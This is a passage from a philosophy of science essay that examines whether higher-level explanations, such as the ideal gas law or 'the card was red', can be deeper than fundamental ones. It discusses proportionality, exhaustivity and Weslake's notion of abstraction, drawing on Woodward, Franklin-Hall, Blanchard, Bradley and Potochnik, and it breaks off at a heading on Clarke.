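Woodward adopted the idea in papers from 2008 and 2010, with some changes. He thinks the claim about scarlet leaves out part of how the pecking depends on the colour, but he does not think this makes it false. He also thinks some explanations leave out more than others. His 2010 version required an explanation to convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and to convey only that, so that different values of the cause always go with different values of the effect.

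The scarlet explanation omits the modal information that maroon would have worked as well. This again raises Weslake's question of whether a lower-level explanation must omit such information or does so only when we state it badly.

### Franklin-Hall on the choice of variables

Franklin-Hall argues that whether the higher-level explanation contains extra information depends on which variables we use. "The card was scarlet" does not specify what other color the card might have been. If the alternative is "not scarlet", the explanation wrongly implies that the pigeon would have ignored a maroon card. But interventionists allow any variable that can take at least two values, so we can use one whose only values are scarlet, which the pigeon pecks at, and cyan, which it does not. This variable meets Woodward's 2010 requirements just as well as "red or not red" does.

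The same trick works for properties other than colour. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever somebody puts 20 grams or more on its back, and somebody puts 30 grams there. "30 grams rather than 10" meets the requirements as well as "at least 20 grams rather than less". Franklin-Hall claims that we can always build a low-level variable in this way, by pairing the exact state that occurred with another exact state that would have led to a different outcome. For the gas, we could pair the actual arrangement of molecules with one that would have led to a different pressure. Proportionality, as Woodward defined it in 2010, therefore does not favour higher levels.

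The scarlet-cyan variable seems inadequate because it does not cover green or maroon cards. So Franklin-Hall considers also requiring the cause variable to be exhaustive, meaning that its values should cover every way the effect, or its absence, could come about. "Red or not red" is more exhaustive than "scarlet or cyan", so this requirement favors it, as we wanted.

But suppose the pigeon would also peck if somebody fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electric current. Then the most exhaustive explanation is that the pigeon saw a red card, was fed, had its chin tickled or had its cerebellum stimulated. We learn very little from this about why it pecked. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract suffer from "explanatory hypoxia".

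The same thing happens with examples from science. An ecologist might explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. An exhaustive explanation would also have to mention floods, human hunters, rabbit influenza and an earthquake that buried the warrens, even though none of these happened.

She then considers using stability, in Woodward's sense of holding under a wide range of background conditions, to favor a lower-level explanation. The red card works only if there is enough light and the nerves from the bird's eyes are intact, while food might work only if air carries the smell. The relation between the combined cause and the pecking depends on all of these conditions, so the relation between red and pecking is more stable. Balancing stability against exhaustivity might lead us to a sensible level.

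Unfortunately, we can write the background conditions into the variable, so that the cause becomes "a red card in good light with working nerves, or food with enough moving air, or…", with the conditions each route requires. No scientist would use this variable, even though it is exhaustive, perfectly stable and meets both of Woodward's requirements.

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need to restrict which variables can appear in good explanations. They could require variables to stand for natural properties, in Lewis's sense, but Woodward sees avoiding such metaphysics as an advantage of his account. They could instead base the restriction on human interests and practices, but a fundamentalist would welcome that, since it suggests that the preference for higher-level explanations has more to do with us than with the explanations.

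### Why red can be better than both

Philosophers call the task of finding the right amount of detail the Goldilocks problem. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that interventionists can solve it without restricting the variables. He thinks Franklin-Hall has misunderstood why exhaustivity matters. On the interventionist account, the purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome, so we should ask which interventions each explanation covers:

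| Intervention | Scarlet rather than cyan | Red rather than not red | Red, tickled or fed rather than none of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the card cyan and change nothing else | No pecking | No pecking | No answer |
| Make the card green and change nothing else | No answer | No pecking | No answer |
| Make the card green and ensure that nobody tickles or feeds the pigeon | No answer | No answer | No pecking |

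The red explanation is more informative than the scarlet-cyan explanation because it covers all the same interventions and more. The combined explanation covers something new, but it omits the fact that changing the card alone would have stopped the pecking. It leaves open the possibility that somebody was tickling the pigeon, in which case a green card would have made no difference. Blanchard concludes that an interventionist can rank the red explanation above the scarlet one without having to rank the combined explanation above the red one.

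The asymmetry arises because green and cyan are alternatives. A card cannot be both all over, so a variable for the card's colour can include them as separate values. Tickling is independent of the card's colour, and adding it to the variable changes what counts as an intervention. To intervene on the combined variable, we have to control the tickling and the feeding as well as the card.

One objection is that an event can be a cause even if changing it would have made no difference. If two people vote for a motion that needs only one vote, each vote is a cause of its passing, but the motion would have passed with only one of them. So "the red card caused the pecking" does not strictly imply that a green card would have prevented it. Blanchard replies that, on most refined accounts of causation, the claim implies that a different card would have made a difference in some suitable circumstances.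 We cannot learn this from the combined explanation either.

Woodward's objection to the combined variable is different from Blanchard's but fits well with it. An experimenter can show the pigeon a red card, tickle it or feed it, each independently of the others, so these should be separate variables. If we merge them, we can no longer represent the fact that a blindfold would stop the card from working but not the tickling. Woodward adds that the other causes are worth including when we want to know why pigeons peck in general, but when only the card caused a particular peck, it is arguably irrelevant that tickling would also have worked.

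These replies seem to me to deal with the problem of explanations that are too abstract, but to give much less support to autonomy. The lower-level explanation they rule out, "scarlet rather than cyan", is a very poor one. Weslake compares the gas law with an explanation that includes laws covering every arrangement of molecules, not with "this arrangement of molecules rather than that one".

The corresponding explanation for the pigeon would use a variable with a separate value for each shade in the spectrum and a rule specifying which shades lead to pecking. Woodward's 2010 requirements count against this explanation, because many shades lead to the same behaviour. But he has since dropped the requirement it fails, partly because of an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a quantity Y equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. It would be strange to fault the explanation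 "Y is 6 because X is 3" on the grounds that Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22.

Woodward's revised version says that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully represents how the effect depends on its causes. He accepts that the list of shades does this as well as "red" does, though less economically. Blanchard is not entirely convinced that Woodward should have dropped the old requirement. But even if "red" is more elegant, the list of shades omits no information about when the pigeon would peck.

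### When the finer details stop mattering

Woodward is satisfied with this tie, and he uses the idea of conditional irrelevance to explain when it occurs. A set of fine-grained variables is irrelevant to an outcome, conditional on some coarser variables, if three things are true:

- some interventions on the coarse variables would change the outcome;
- some interventions on the fine-grained variables would change it too; and
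- once we fix the coarse variables, no further intervention on the fine-grained ones would change it.

Suppose a lift has an alarm that sounds when the load is over 300 kilograms. Three passengers weigh 70, 90 and 110 kilograms, a total of 270, so the alarm is silent. If we hand the lightest passenger a 40-kilogram suitcase, the total rises to 310 and the alarm sounds, so his load can make a difference. But as long as the total stays at 270, the alarm will be silent however the weight is divided among the passengers. Given the total, the individual loads are irrelevant, so we can replace three numbers with one.

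As with the gas, multiple realization is not enough. A second lift might have an alarm that also sounds when there are more than 200 kilograms on the left side. Many combinations of loads still add up to 270 kilograms, but whether the alarm sounds now depends on how the weight is distributed. It is silent with 135 kilograms on each side and sounds with 210 on the left and 60 on the right. The total alone no longer makes the individual loads irrelevant, although the total and the load on the left together would.

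Whether there are coarse variables like these depends on the system and on what we want to explain. The total weight is enough to explain the alarm, but not why one corner of the floor has worn out. Woodward notes that for some systems and outcomes, we may be unable to formulate or measure any suitable coarse variables, and then we may be unable to explain the outcome at all. So the success of higher-level explanations is not just a result of our limited abilities.

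A fundamentalist can agree with all of this. Somebody who knows the three loads and how the alarm works can deduce the modal information that the individual loads do not matter once we know the total, so nothing is missing from the more detailed explanation. Autonomy requires that we gain something by using the total, and conditional irrelevance shows only that doing so is harmless.

### Bradley on informative beliefs

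Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that we value informative beliefs in general, and that removing a detail sometimes makes an explanation more informative. On this view, we do not value higher-level explanations for leaving things out. One claim is more informative, or logically stronger, than another if it entails the other and the other does not entail it.

An example from Jackson and Pettit shows how this works. Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. Consider two possible generalizations:

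- If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed.
- If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed.

The generalization about anyone is stronger, because it entails the one about Bob and similar claims about everybody else in the hall. Removing a detail from the "if" part of a conditional strengthens the conditional, but removing one from the particular component of the explanation weakens that component, since "Bob coughed" entails "someone coughed" and not the reverse. Bradley therefore thinks the best explanation combines the fact that Bob coughed with the generalization that anyone's cough annoys the conductor. People who want more detail are right about the particular component, and people who want less are right about the "if" part of the general component.

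Bradley uses this to reconsider the cracked glass. "Molecule A hit the glass" seems worse than "the water was boiling", but it isn't more informative, since it leaves out all the other molecules. If we added the positions and momenta of enough molecules to guarantee that the water was boiling, the microscopic explanation would be at least as good. This agrees with Weslake's reply to Jackson and Pettit, but Bradley rejects Weslake's main argument for valuing abstraction, which is that it best explains why autonomy is true. Bradley calls this circular, because someone who denies autonomy has nothing to explain. The charge seems fair against that argument, but not against Weslake's additional examples from scientific practice.

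On this account, removing detail does not always improve an explanation. We might explain why morphine put someone to sleep by saying that it has a "dormitive power", which means a power to cause sleep. This explanation relies on the generalization that things with a power to cause sleep cause sleep, which is uninformative because it is true whatever the world is like. Bradley thinks that higher-level generalizations get worse whenever they use terms defined only by what something does.

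The demand for detail in the particular component has the awkward consequence that seemingly irrelevant facts can improve an explanation. Suppose Socrates died because he drank hemlock, and he held the cup in his left hand. Bradley accepts that adding the fact about his hand improves the explanation, and attributes our reluctance to agree to our limited time and the conventions of conversation. He imagines someone who believes that a god gives the antidote to anyone who drinks with their right hand. That person would need to know which hand Socrates used to understand why he died. But this shows only that the fact could clear up a false belief, not that it helps to explain the death for anyone who does not believe in the god.

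In the case of the gas, logical strength seems to favour fundamental physics, and Bradley does not claim that it always favours higher-level sciences. Given molecular definitions of temperature and pressure, the laws of mechanics entail what the gas law does about almost every arrangement of molecules, and much more. Bradley stays neutral about whether generalizations should use higher-level or lower-level terms, but by strength alone the laws of mechanics are the better general component. The complete list of positions and momenta is also the stronger particular component, since the temperature and volume follow from it, but for Weslake this list makes the molecular explanation less abstract.

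## Abstraction as a property of whole explanations

A complete list of positions and momenta is the most informative possible description of the gas, but it restricts the molecular explanation to gases that start in exactly that arrangement. Weslake bases his account of depth on this restriction. Scope and invariance are properties of a generalization, and neither depends on the values we put into it.

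The ranking reverses when we consider each law together with the values used in the explanation. A vast number of possible gases have one mole at 300 kelvin in 50 litres, but very few have their molecules in any one exact arrangement. The mechanical explanation therefore applies to fewer possible systems than the gas-law explanation, even though the laws of mechanics are broader than the gas law. Weslake calls the mechanical explanation "hyperconcrete", a word he takes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel.

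### Four particles and a dial

We cannot count the arrangements of a gas, but we can count those of a small machine. Suppose a machine contains four particles, each of which is on (1) or off (0), and a dial that shows how many are on. If only the second and third particles are on, the arrangement is 0110. There are 16 possible arrangements:

| Dial reading | Arrangements | How many |
|---|---|---|
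| 0 | 0000 | 1 |
| 1 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 4 |
| 2 | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 | 6 |
| 3 | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 4 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 |

The particles are at 0110, and we want to explain why the dial reads 2. In the micro explanation, the particular component is "0110" and the general component is a rule that assigns a reading to each of the 16 arrangements. In the dial explanation, the particular component is "two are on" and the general component is that the reading equals the number of particles that are on.

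The micro rule lets us answer 16 w-questions, counting the one about the actual arrangement, while the dial rule lets us answer only 5. The micro explanation also covers changes to individual particles. If somebody had also switched on the first particle, the arrangement would have been 1110 and the dial would have read 3. We cannot work this out from "two are on", because the first particle might be on already. So the micro explanation is deeper in terms of invariance.

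Abstraction reverses the order, because the less detailed description fits more arrangements. "0110" fits one arrangement, while "two are on" fits six, including 0110. The difference grows quickly with the size of the machine. With 100 particles, 50 of them on, a complete list still fits one arrangement, while "50 are on" fits about 10²⁹.

### The ordering in set terms

Weslake defines abstraction in words, but we can reconstruct the definition in terms of sets. For an explanation E, let P(E) be the set of logically possible systems that have the values cited in its particular component. Let G(E) be the set of logically possible systems in which its general component holds. The explanation applies to the systems that belong to both sets:

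S(E) = P(E) ∩ G(E)

An explanation E₁ is more abstract than another explanation E₂ if and only if

S(E₂) ⊂ S(E₁)

where the symbol ⊂ means that the first set is contained in the second and is not equal to it. In other words, E₁ applies to every logically possible system that E₂ applies to, and to some more. For the machine, E₂ is the micro explanation and E₁ is the dial explanation.

Abstraction only partially orders explanations, and Weslake does not think there is a measure of how abstract each one is. Infinitely many physical systems fit a typical explanation, so counting them does not help. He adds, crediting an anonymous referee, that a measure is easy to define but hard to justify.

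The difficulty arises even with four particles. Consider two further ways of explaining why the dial reads 2, both using the dial rule:

- Exactly one of the first two particles is on, and exactly one of the last two. This fits 1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101.
- The second particle is on, and so is exactly one of the others. This fits 1100, 0110 and 0101.

If we count arrangements, the explanation that mentions pairs fits 4 and the one that mentions the second particle fits 3. But suppose that the second particle glows red, green or blue when it is on, and that the colour makes no difference to the dial. If we count each colour separately, the explanation that mentions pairs fits 8 arrangements and the one that mentions the second particle fits 9. The ranking depends on whether we count the colours, and it is hard to see what could justify either choice.

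On Weslake's ordering, neither of these explanations is more abstract than the other, because 1010 fits only one of them and 1100 fits only the other. But "two are on" is more abstract than both, and "0110" is less abstract than both, whether or not we count the colours. Such comparisons are enough for autonomy, because Weslake only has to compare the gas law explanation with the molecular explanation of the same pressure. He accepts that the lack of a measure gives some support to doubts about whether we can compare the depth of explanations of unrelated things, such as a gas's pressure and a recession.

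The set formulation also seems to avoid a technical problem that Weslake mentions but does not discuss. Sober raises it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999). Let A be one specific way of being P, and B one specific way of being Q. "If P then Q" looks more general than "if A then B", because more things are P than are A. But these laws are logically equivalent to their contrapositives, "if not Q then not P" and "if not B then not A". More things are not B than are not Q, so now the lower-level law looks more general. With the set formulation, we ask in which systems a law holds. Logically equivalent laws hold in exactly the same systems, so rewording a law leaves S(E) unchanged.

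### What "applies to" requires

A gas at 75 litres obeys the gas law, but it does not have the volume that our explanation cites, so it lies outside S(E). This is easy to miss because much of the gas law's appeal is that we can use it to calculate the pressure at 75 litres, which is a matter of invariance rather than abstraction. An explanation's abstraction depends only on systems with the same outcome, which makes it similar to Imbert's "would-still" questions.

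The generalization must hold too. Suppose two particles are on in a machine whose dial has jammed at 2. The cited value and the reading are both correct, but the dial would read 2 however many particles were on, so the dial explanation does not apply to this machine.

Clarke (2015), in *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*, also clarifies what it means to "apply" an explanation to another case. He takes it to require that the two cases share some of the cited factors and that these factors help us understand both. He imagines that Eve takes 2,500 milligrams of mescaline and hallucinates, when 1,000 would have been enough. "She took over 1,000 milligrams" is logically more modest than "she took 2,500 milligrams", because the exact claim entails the vaguer one but not the reverse. If a monkey called Mojo hallucinates after taking 1,500 milligrams,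 the modest explanation may apply to him, but the exact one cannot.

Clarke distinguishes this modesty from the scope of a generalization. We can extend a law about humans to all mammals without changing what we say about Eve's dose, and we can replace her exact dose with "over 1,000 milligrams" without changing the law. He suggests that Weslake's abstraction may be the modesty of the cited factors. This fits the gas example, in which the molecular explanation is less abstract because of its particular component. But S(E) also depends on the general component, and a more modest explanation is not always more abstract.

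Suppose we explain the reading of 2 with much thinner generalizations:

- The arrangement is 0110, and whenever it is 0110, the dial reads 2.
- Two particles are on, and whenever two are on, the dial reads 2.

A badly wired machine might give a reading of 2 for 0110 but 3 for 1100. When this machine is at 0110, the explanation that cites the exact arrangement applies to it, but the explanation that cites the number does not, because its generalization is false of that machine. So neither explanation is more abstract than the other, although "two are on" is less specific than "0110". This follows from Bradley's point that removing a detail from the "if" part of a generalization makes it stronger, since a stronger generalization holds in fewer logically possible systems.

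The gas example avoids this problem because the molecular explanation uses the laws of mechanics, which cover every arrangement of molecules. When those laws govern a gas of the right kind, the gas law also holds, except in highly unusual arrangements. The general component of the gas law explanation therefore applies to every system that the molecular explanation applies to.

### From supervenience to the ordering

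According to Weslake, a higher-level explanation is more abstract than a fundamental one whenever it supervenes on the fundamental explanation and is multiply realizable by it. Supervenience ensures that the higher-level explanation applies wherever the fundamental one does. For a gas, fixing the molecules and the laws also fixes the temperature, the volume and whether the gas law holds. Multiple realization ensures that the higher-level explanation also applies to some other systems, such as gases with the same temperature but different molecular motions.

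This is why Weslake expects autonomy to be common. But supervenience of the variables does not guarantee supervenience of the whole explanation. With the second lift alarm, which also sounds when there is too much weight on the left, the total load still supervenes on the individual loads, but a rule based only on the total is false. The explanation in terms of the total therefore does not apply to this lift. The ordering follows only if the higher-level generalization is also true, which depends on the system.

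### Why logically possible systems count

Weslake counts all logically possible systems, not just the physically possible ones that the actual laws of nature allow, because some explanations would still work if the laws were different. Putnam's square peg would fail to go through the round hole in any possible world where the basic laws about rigid bodies hold, and the gas law does not depend on whether the underlying mechanics is Newtonian or quantum. Weslake thinks this independence from the actual laws is part of what makes such explanations deep.

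Whether we count physically or logically possible arrangements can affect the ranking. Suppose a law of nature ruled out every arrangement with two particles on except 0110. "Two are on" and "0110" would then fit the same physically possible arrangements, and the two explanations would tie. But the other five arrangements would still be logically possible, so the dial explanation would be more abstract if we counted those too.

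Sober was puzzled by Putnam's claim that even if only ordinary protoplasm could physically realize human psychology, identifying psychological states with their physical realizations would have no explanatory value. Sober replied that a higher-level term with only one possible physical realization would apply to exactly the same objects as that realization, so the higher-level explanation could not have the advantage of being more general. But it could still be more general if we count logically possible systems, because beings made of something else might have had the same psychology under different laws.

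Weslake's claim that the laws of mechanics have a wider scope than the gas law holds only if he is comparing physically possible systems. Some logically possible gases obey PV = nRT under a different mechanics, so neither law's range contains the other's across all logically possible systems. This does not affect the comparison of whole explanations, but it means that Weslake uses physical possibility to show that scope favours physics and logical possibility to show that abstraction does not.

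### What abstraction costs

Weslake holds that abstraction must be traded off against scope and invariance. The dial explanation fits six arrangements instead of one, but its rule answers 5 w-questions instead of 16.

If abstraction were all that mattered, we could go further and replace the dial rule with "whenever two are on, the dial reads 2". The new explanation applies to every machine the old one did, and also to machines that misread every number except 2. It is more abstract, but we can no longer use it to say what the dial would have read with three particles on.

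The same happens with Weslake's example of the planets. The generalization "whenever P, then E" only linked the planets' earlier positions and momenta, P, to their later configuration, E. Newton's laws seemed to explain E far more deeply. But if Newton's laws hold in a system that starts from P, "whenever P, then E" holds there too. It also holds in many logically possible systems with other laws. The nearly worthless explanation is therefore more abstract than Newton's, so depth cannot consist of abstraction alone. Weslake does not claim that it does. He accepts the interventionist account, which also requires an explanation to answer w-questions about other outcomes.

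A good trade gains a lot of abstraction for a small loss of invariance. Weslake thinks it is a contingent fact that our world allows such trades, and he takes the existence of the higher-level sciences as evidence that it does. Physics partly explains why such trades are possible. For example, physicists use renormalization group methods to show that many microscopic differences between materials do not affect certain kinds of large-scale behaviour.

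Some trades are worse. Sober considers a case in which cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. The probability that a smoker gets lung cancer is then a weighted average:

Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking)

Suppose that A₁ gives a 20% chance of cancer and A₂ a 10% chance, and that half of all smokers inhale A₁ and the other half A₂. Smoking then gives a 15% chance. "She smoked" applies to more people than "she inhaled A₁", but neither carcinogen gives anyone a 15% chance. Sober adds that the two carcinogens might tend to produce different tumours, which respond to different treatments. An oncologist would then have good reason to prefer the less abstract explanation.

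Weslake suggests that the balance between invariance and abstraction differs across sciences. Fundamental physics has the most invariance, and other sciences have less of it but more abstraction. He places the sciences on a continuum from physics up to the social sciences. But he offers no formula for how much invariance a gain in abstraction is worth, and it is difficult to see how he could, since he has only a partial ordering of each.

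### Putnam and Kitcher on generality

Putnam used the square peg to argue for the value of generality. In the version Sober describes, a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg with edges of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole, but the opposite corners of each face are about 1.33 inches apart, so it will not go through the round one. Putnam thought a calculation from the positions of all the atoms would be a "terrible" explanation of this, if it was an explanation at all. He held that a more general explanation is objectively superior because one of the aims of science is to find laws.

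Sober replies that there may be laws about the atoms too, and that science aims at depth as well as breadth. He thinks there is no objective rule about which is better. Weslake agrees that the more general explanation is not always better, but he still thinks the geometrical explanation is objectively superior in one respect, its abstraction. He does not rely on Putnam's idea, which Strevens shares, that abstraction is valuable because the omitted details are irrelevant to the outcome.

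Philip Kitcher also connects explanation with generality, but he argues in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989) that we cannot judge explanations one at a time. On his theory, an explanation is a derivation that belongs to the "explanatory store", the set of derivations that best unifies what a scientific community believes. A set is more unified if it yields more conclusions, uses fewer patterns of argument and has more stringent patterns, meaning that derivations with the same pattern must have more in common. For example, biologists can use the schema "organisms with two copies of A develop P" for many traits, replacing A with the name of a gene variant and P with the trait. By contrast, we can compare how abstract two explanations are without considering anything else that scientists believe.

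Weslake goes through three problems that Hitchcock and Woodward raised for Kitcher, and argues that his own account avoids them:

- If the microwave background radiation has the same temperature throughout the universe, we can derive its temperature at one place after another. This uses one pattern to reach a great many conclusions, but it answers no w-questions.
- Suppose one neural mechanism is common and another is rare, and we can use each to answer the same range of w-questions. On Kitcher's theory, the common one provides the better explanation because it unifies more actual cases. Intuitively, the two are equally good.
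- Kitcher's way of ruling out bad explanations seems to leave no room for two explanations of the same thing, one more unified than the other. If so, he cannot rank the two explanations of the gas.

Abstraction avoids the problem about neural mechanisms because it concerns possible cases, and a rare mechanism may have as many of those as a common one. It also allows two explanations of the same pressure to differ in depth. But Weslake can reject the derivations in the problem about the radiation only because he also accepts the interventionist requirement that explanations answer w-questions; abstraction does not rule them out.

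### Explanations that leave out different things

Weslake's ordering requires that one explanation apply wherever the other does. Potochnik (2010), in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived*, argues that real explanations at different levels are seldom related in this way. She grants that higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones and are often multiply realized. But lower-level sciences address their own questions, and their explanations rarely cite all the properties on which a higher-level property supervenes.

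The properties on which a higher-level property supervenes can be very complicated even in a single case. Suppose you put a dollar bill into a vending machine and get a candy bar. This is an economic exchange partly because similar bills circulate elsewhere and because the machine operates on someone's behalf. Giving up the bill and receiving the candy would not be enough, since a marooned explorer might throw away her cash just as her only companion hands her the last candy bar, and that would not be an economic exchange. An ordinary physical explanation of how the candy dropped would not include all these facts.

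Evolutionary biology provides a more important example. Genes are parts of organisms, so philosophers usually treat genetic explanations as lower-level than explanations that cite phenotypes, the observable characteristics of organisms. But phenotypes do not supervene on genes alone, because they also depend on the environment, the rest of the organism and sometimes other organisms. The two kinds of explanation therefore leave out different things:

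| | Genetic explanation | Phenotypic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | how selection and inheritance change the frequency of genotypes | how the environment favours a trait |
| Leaves out | why the environment favours the trait | which genes influence the trait |
| Example | one model of the evolution of any advantageous trait that two genes influence | one model of when reproduction begins in the life cycle, covering many species |

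Each explanation applies to some populations that the other does not, so neither is more abstract. The same is true of the two intermediate explanations of the dial reading, one of which mentioned pairs of particles and the other the second particle.

Potochnik concludes that explanations at different levels have different types of generality, and that the type we need depends on the research. To explain why humans have larger brains than other hominids, an evolutionary ecologist would look for what made large brains advantageous, while a developmental biologist would look for the pathways by which they grow. She thinks greater generality of the right type always improves an explanation, but that it need not come from moving to a higher level. She also finds the framework of levels "somewhat forced".

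Weslake accepts her argument about the explanations scientists actually give. His claim concerns ideally complete explanations, which include everything the variables of a given science can express. Genetic and phenotypic explanations both omit a great deal of microphysical detail. Each can therefore be more abstract than a complete physical explanation of the same evolutionary change, even though neither is more abstract than the other.

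This is enough to defend autonomy, which only requires comparing other sciences with fundamental physics. It gives much less support to the continuum from physics to the social sciences, because Potochnik's example includes two biological explanations that cannot be ranked by abstraction.

The reply also requires a very broad sense of "complete". The economic explanation of the vending machine is more abstract than the physical one only if the physical explanation includes everything that makes the event an exchange, such as the circulation of other dollar bills. If the physical explanation covered only the machine and its customer, it would also apply to possible worlds where nobody uses dollars as money. The economic explanation would not apply to those worlds, so neither explanation would be more abstract. But a physicist explaining how the candy bar drops would have no reason to mention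 dollar bills in another city, because they have no effect on the drop. The gas example avoids this problem because the gas's temperature and volume depend only on what is in the cylinder.

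## Whether disjunctions make abstraction too cheap

If an explanation becomes more abstract, and therefore deeper, by applying to more possible systems, it seems we could easily deepen any explanation by joining it to an unrelated one with "or". The combined explanation would apply to every system that either part applies to. Weslake thinks a simple rule can exclude most such explanations, but the rule does not exclude one that poses a problem for the gas example itself.

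### Planets or gas

Suppose we want to explain why the planets are in configuration E. Weslake's crude case starts from a disjunction (an "or" statement): either the planets began with positions and momenta P, or a certain chamber of gas began in a certain macroscopic state. Its law, which he calls L4, is the disjunction of Newton's laws and the ideal gas law. This explanation is more general than one that uses Newton's laws alone, because it covers the gas as well as the planets, but nobody would call it a deeper explanation of either the planets or the gas.

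If we take each "or" literally, E does not follow. Both disjunctions could be true because the gas is in the right state and obeys the gas law, while the planets are somewhere else and moving in some other way. To deduce E, we have to read L4 as applying Newton's laws to planets and the gas law to gases, and we have to add that we are dealing with planets. The explanation then no longer applies to any gas, so it loses the extra generality.

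Weslake instead thinks the problem is that part of the explanation is redundant, whichever thing we are explaining. We could delete everything about gases and know just as much about why the planets are where they are. He therefore restates his measure so that abstraction requires as much generality as possible without explanatory redundancy. He credits Strevens with essentially the same solution. Strevens wants a causal model to be cohesive, which Weslake takes to mean that as many of its elements as possible should be causally active. The gas law is not causally active in a model of the planets.

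Hitchcock and Woodward had discussed a similar case, but with "and" instead of "or". They join Galileo's law of free fall to the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The combined law has wider scope than either law alone, since it covers both falling objects and gases. But it is no better than Galileo's law at explaining why an object took three seconds to fall. Its additional predictions are about other objects, not about what would happen to this object's falling time if someone intervened on the object.

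Hitchcock and Woodward use the same test on an old problem about explaining laws. We can deduce Galileo's law, at least approximately, from Newton's laws, which seems to explain it. We can also deduce it from the combined law, but that deduction obviously explains nothing. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a 1948 footnote that they did not know how to distinguish the two deductions. Hitchcock and Woodward answer that Newton's laws show what Galileo's law depends on. If the Earth had twice its mass and the same radius, objects would fall according to h = 9.8t² instead of h = 4.9t², and a drop of 44.1 metres would take about 2.1 seconds instead of three. The combined law contains no variable that we could change to make Galileo's law false.

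Weslake needs a special rule against gerrymandered laws because they add depth on his measure, whereas they add none on the interventionists' measure. To apply his rule, we need to know which parts of an explanation are explanatory, and abstraction alone does not settle that. This is not a serious difficulty for him, since he accepts the interventionist account and can use its test. But it makes abstraction less independent of other theories of explanation than he suggests when he says that its appeal does not depend on the details of any of them.

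### A disjunction of microstates

In the harder case, which uses only molecules, we replace the exact arrangement in the molecular explanation with an infinite disjunction of all the physically possible arrangements compatible with the gas's macroscopic state. We say that the molecules were arranged in this way, or in that way, and so on, and we keep the laws of mechanics as the general component.

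For the machine with four particles and a dial, we can replace "the arrangement was 0110" with "the arrangement was 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 or 0011" and keep the 16-line rule that gives a reading for each arrangement. The new explanation fits the same six arrangements as "two are on". The 16-line rule also holds for the same machines as the rule that the dial shows how many particles are on, because the two rules give the same reading for every arrangement. The disjunctive explanation and the dial explanation therefore apply to exactly the same systems, and neither is more abstract.

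A tie on abstraction is a problem for autonomy. We can still answer more w-questions with the disjunctive explanation's 16-line rule than with the dial rule. If the dial explanation does worse on invariance and is only equally abstract, it is no longer deeper in any respect.

The same thing happens with the gas as long as we consider only one set of physical laws. The few unusual arrangements that would lead to another pressure don't affect the comparison. The gas law fails for them, so the gas law explanation doesn't apply to them and we can leave them off the list of microstates.

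Weslake's rule against redundancy does not help here. If five of the six arrangements on the list are redundant because the machine was not in them, the same objection applies to "two are on", which leaves open the same five possibilities. Objecting to them only when they are written out is objecting to the wording. They also differ from the gas in L4, which had nothing to do with the planets, because every arrangement on the list would have produced the reading we want to explain.

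### The same gas under different laws

Weslake replies that the disjunctive explanation is less abstract than it looks. He says the gas law does not depend on whether the underlying mechanics is Newtonian or quantum. The disjunctive explanation uses one particular mechanics, so it applies only to gases that obey that mechanics, however many molecular arrangements it lists. The gas law explanation therefore applies to some physically impossible gases that the disjunctive one does not cover. These gases count because Weslake defines abstraction in terms of logically possible systems.

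The claim about physics is true of the gas in his example, but not of every gas. In quantum mechanics, particles behave partly like waves, and lighter and slower particles have longer wavelengths. A typical wavelength for a particle of mass m in a gas at temperature T is

λ = h / √(2πmkT)

where h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. If λ is much shorter than the distance between particles, the waves barely overlap, and the pressure is almost what it would be under Newtonian mechanics. For nitrogen at 300 kelvin, λ is about 0.019 nanometres. With one mole in 50 litres, the molecules are about 4.4 nanometres apart, some 230 times as far. The overlap of the waves then changes the pressure of 49,900 pascals by less than a thousandth of a pascal. The size of the molecules and the attraction between them matter much more, but they would cause departures from the gas law under Newtonian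 mechanics too.

The law fails badly for light particles packed closely together. Physicists often treat the electrons that carry current through copper as a gas. At room temperature, this formula gives them a wavelength of about 4.3 nanometres, but they are only about 0.23 nanometres apart. Their pressure is roughly a hundred times what the gas law predicts.

The choice between Newtonian and quantum mechanics can therefore affect whether a gas obeys the gas law, but both lead to the law when the gas is warm and dilute enough. That is enough for Weslake, who only has to find some logically possible gases that fit the gas law explanation and not the disjunctive one. An imaginary nitrogen made of tiny Newtonian balls is such a gas, since real nitrogen obeys quantum mechanics.

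He could also have used a much smaller change. If the attraction between nitrogen molecules were one per cent stronger, the actual laws of physics would be false of the gas, but its pressure at 300 kelvin in 50 litres would still be very close to 49,900 pascals. Most higher-level explanations would probably still hold under some small change of this kind.

Weslake concedes that some macroscopic explanations may apply only to physically possible systems, and he accepts that these are no deeper than the corresponding disjunctions of microstates. We would still prefer the macroscopic explanations, but he does not think this preference would reflect a difference in explanatory value. It need not be just a matter of convenience, either. He mentions a suggestion by the philosopher of science Christopher Pincock that the macroscopic explanations might have advantages for confirmation.

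The concession limits Weslake's general claim about the sciences. Supervenience and multiple realization are no longer enough to make a higher-level explanation more abstract, because the realizations must include physically impossible ones, as he adds in a note. If they do not, the disjunctive molecular explanation is still deeper, by the standard of abstraction, than the one that cites a single arrangement, which seems right. But both explanations belong to fundamental physics, so a fundamentalist can agree.

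### Clarke's longer list

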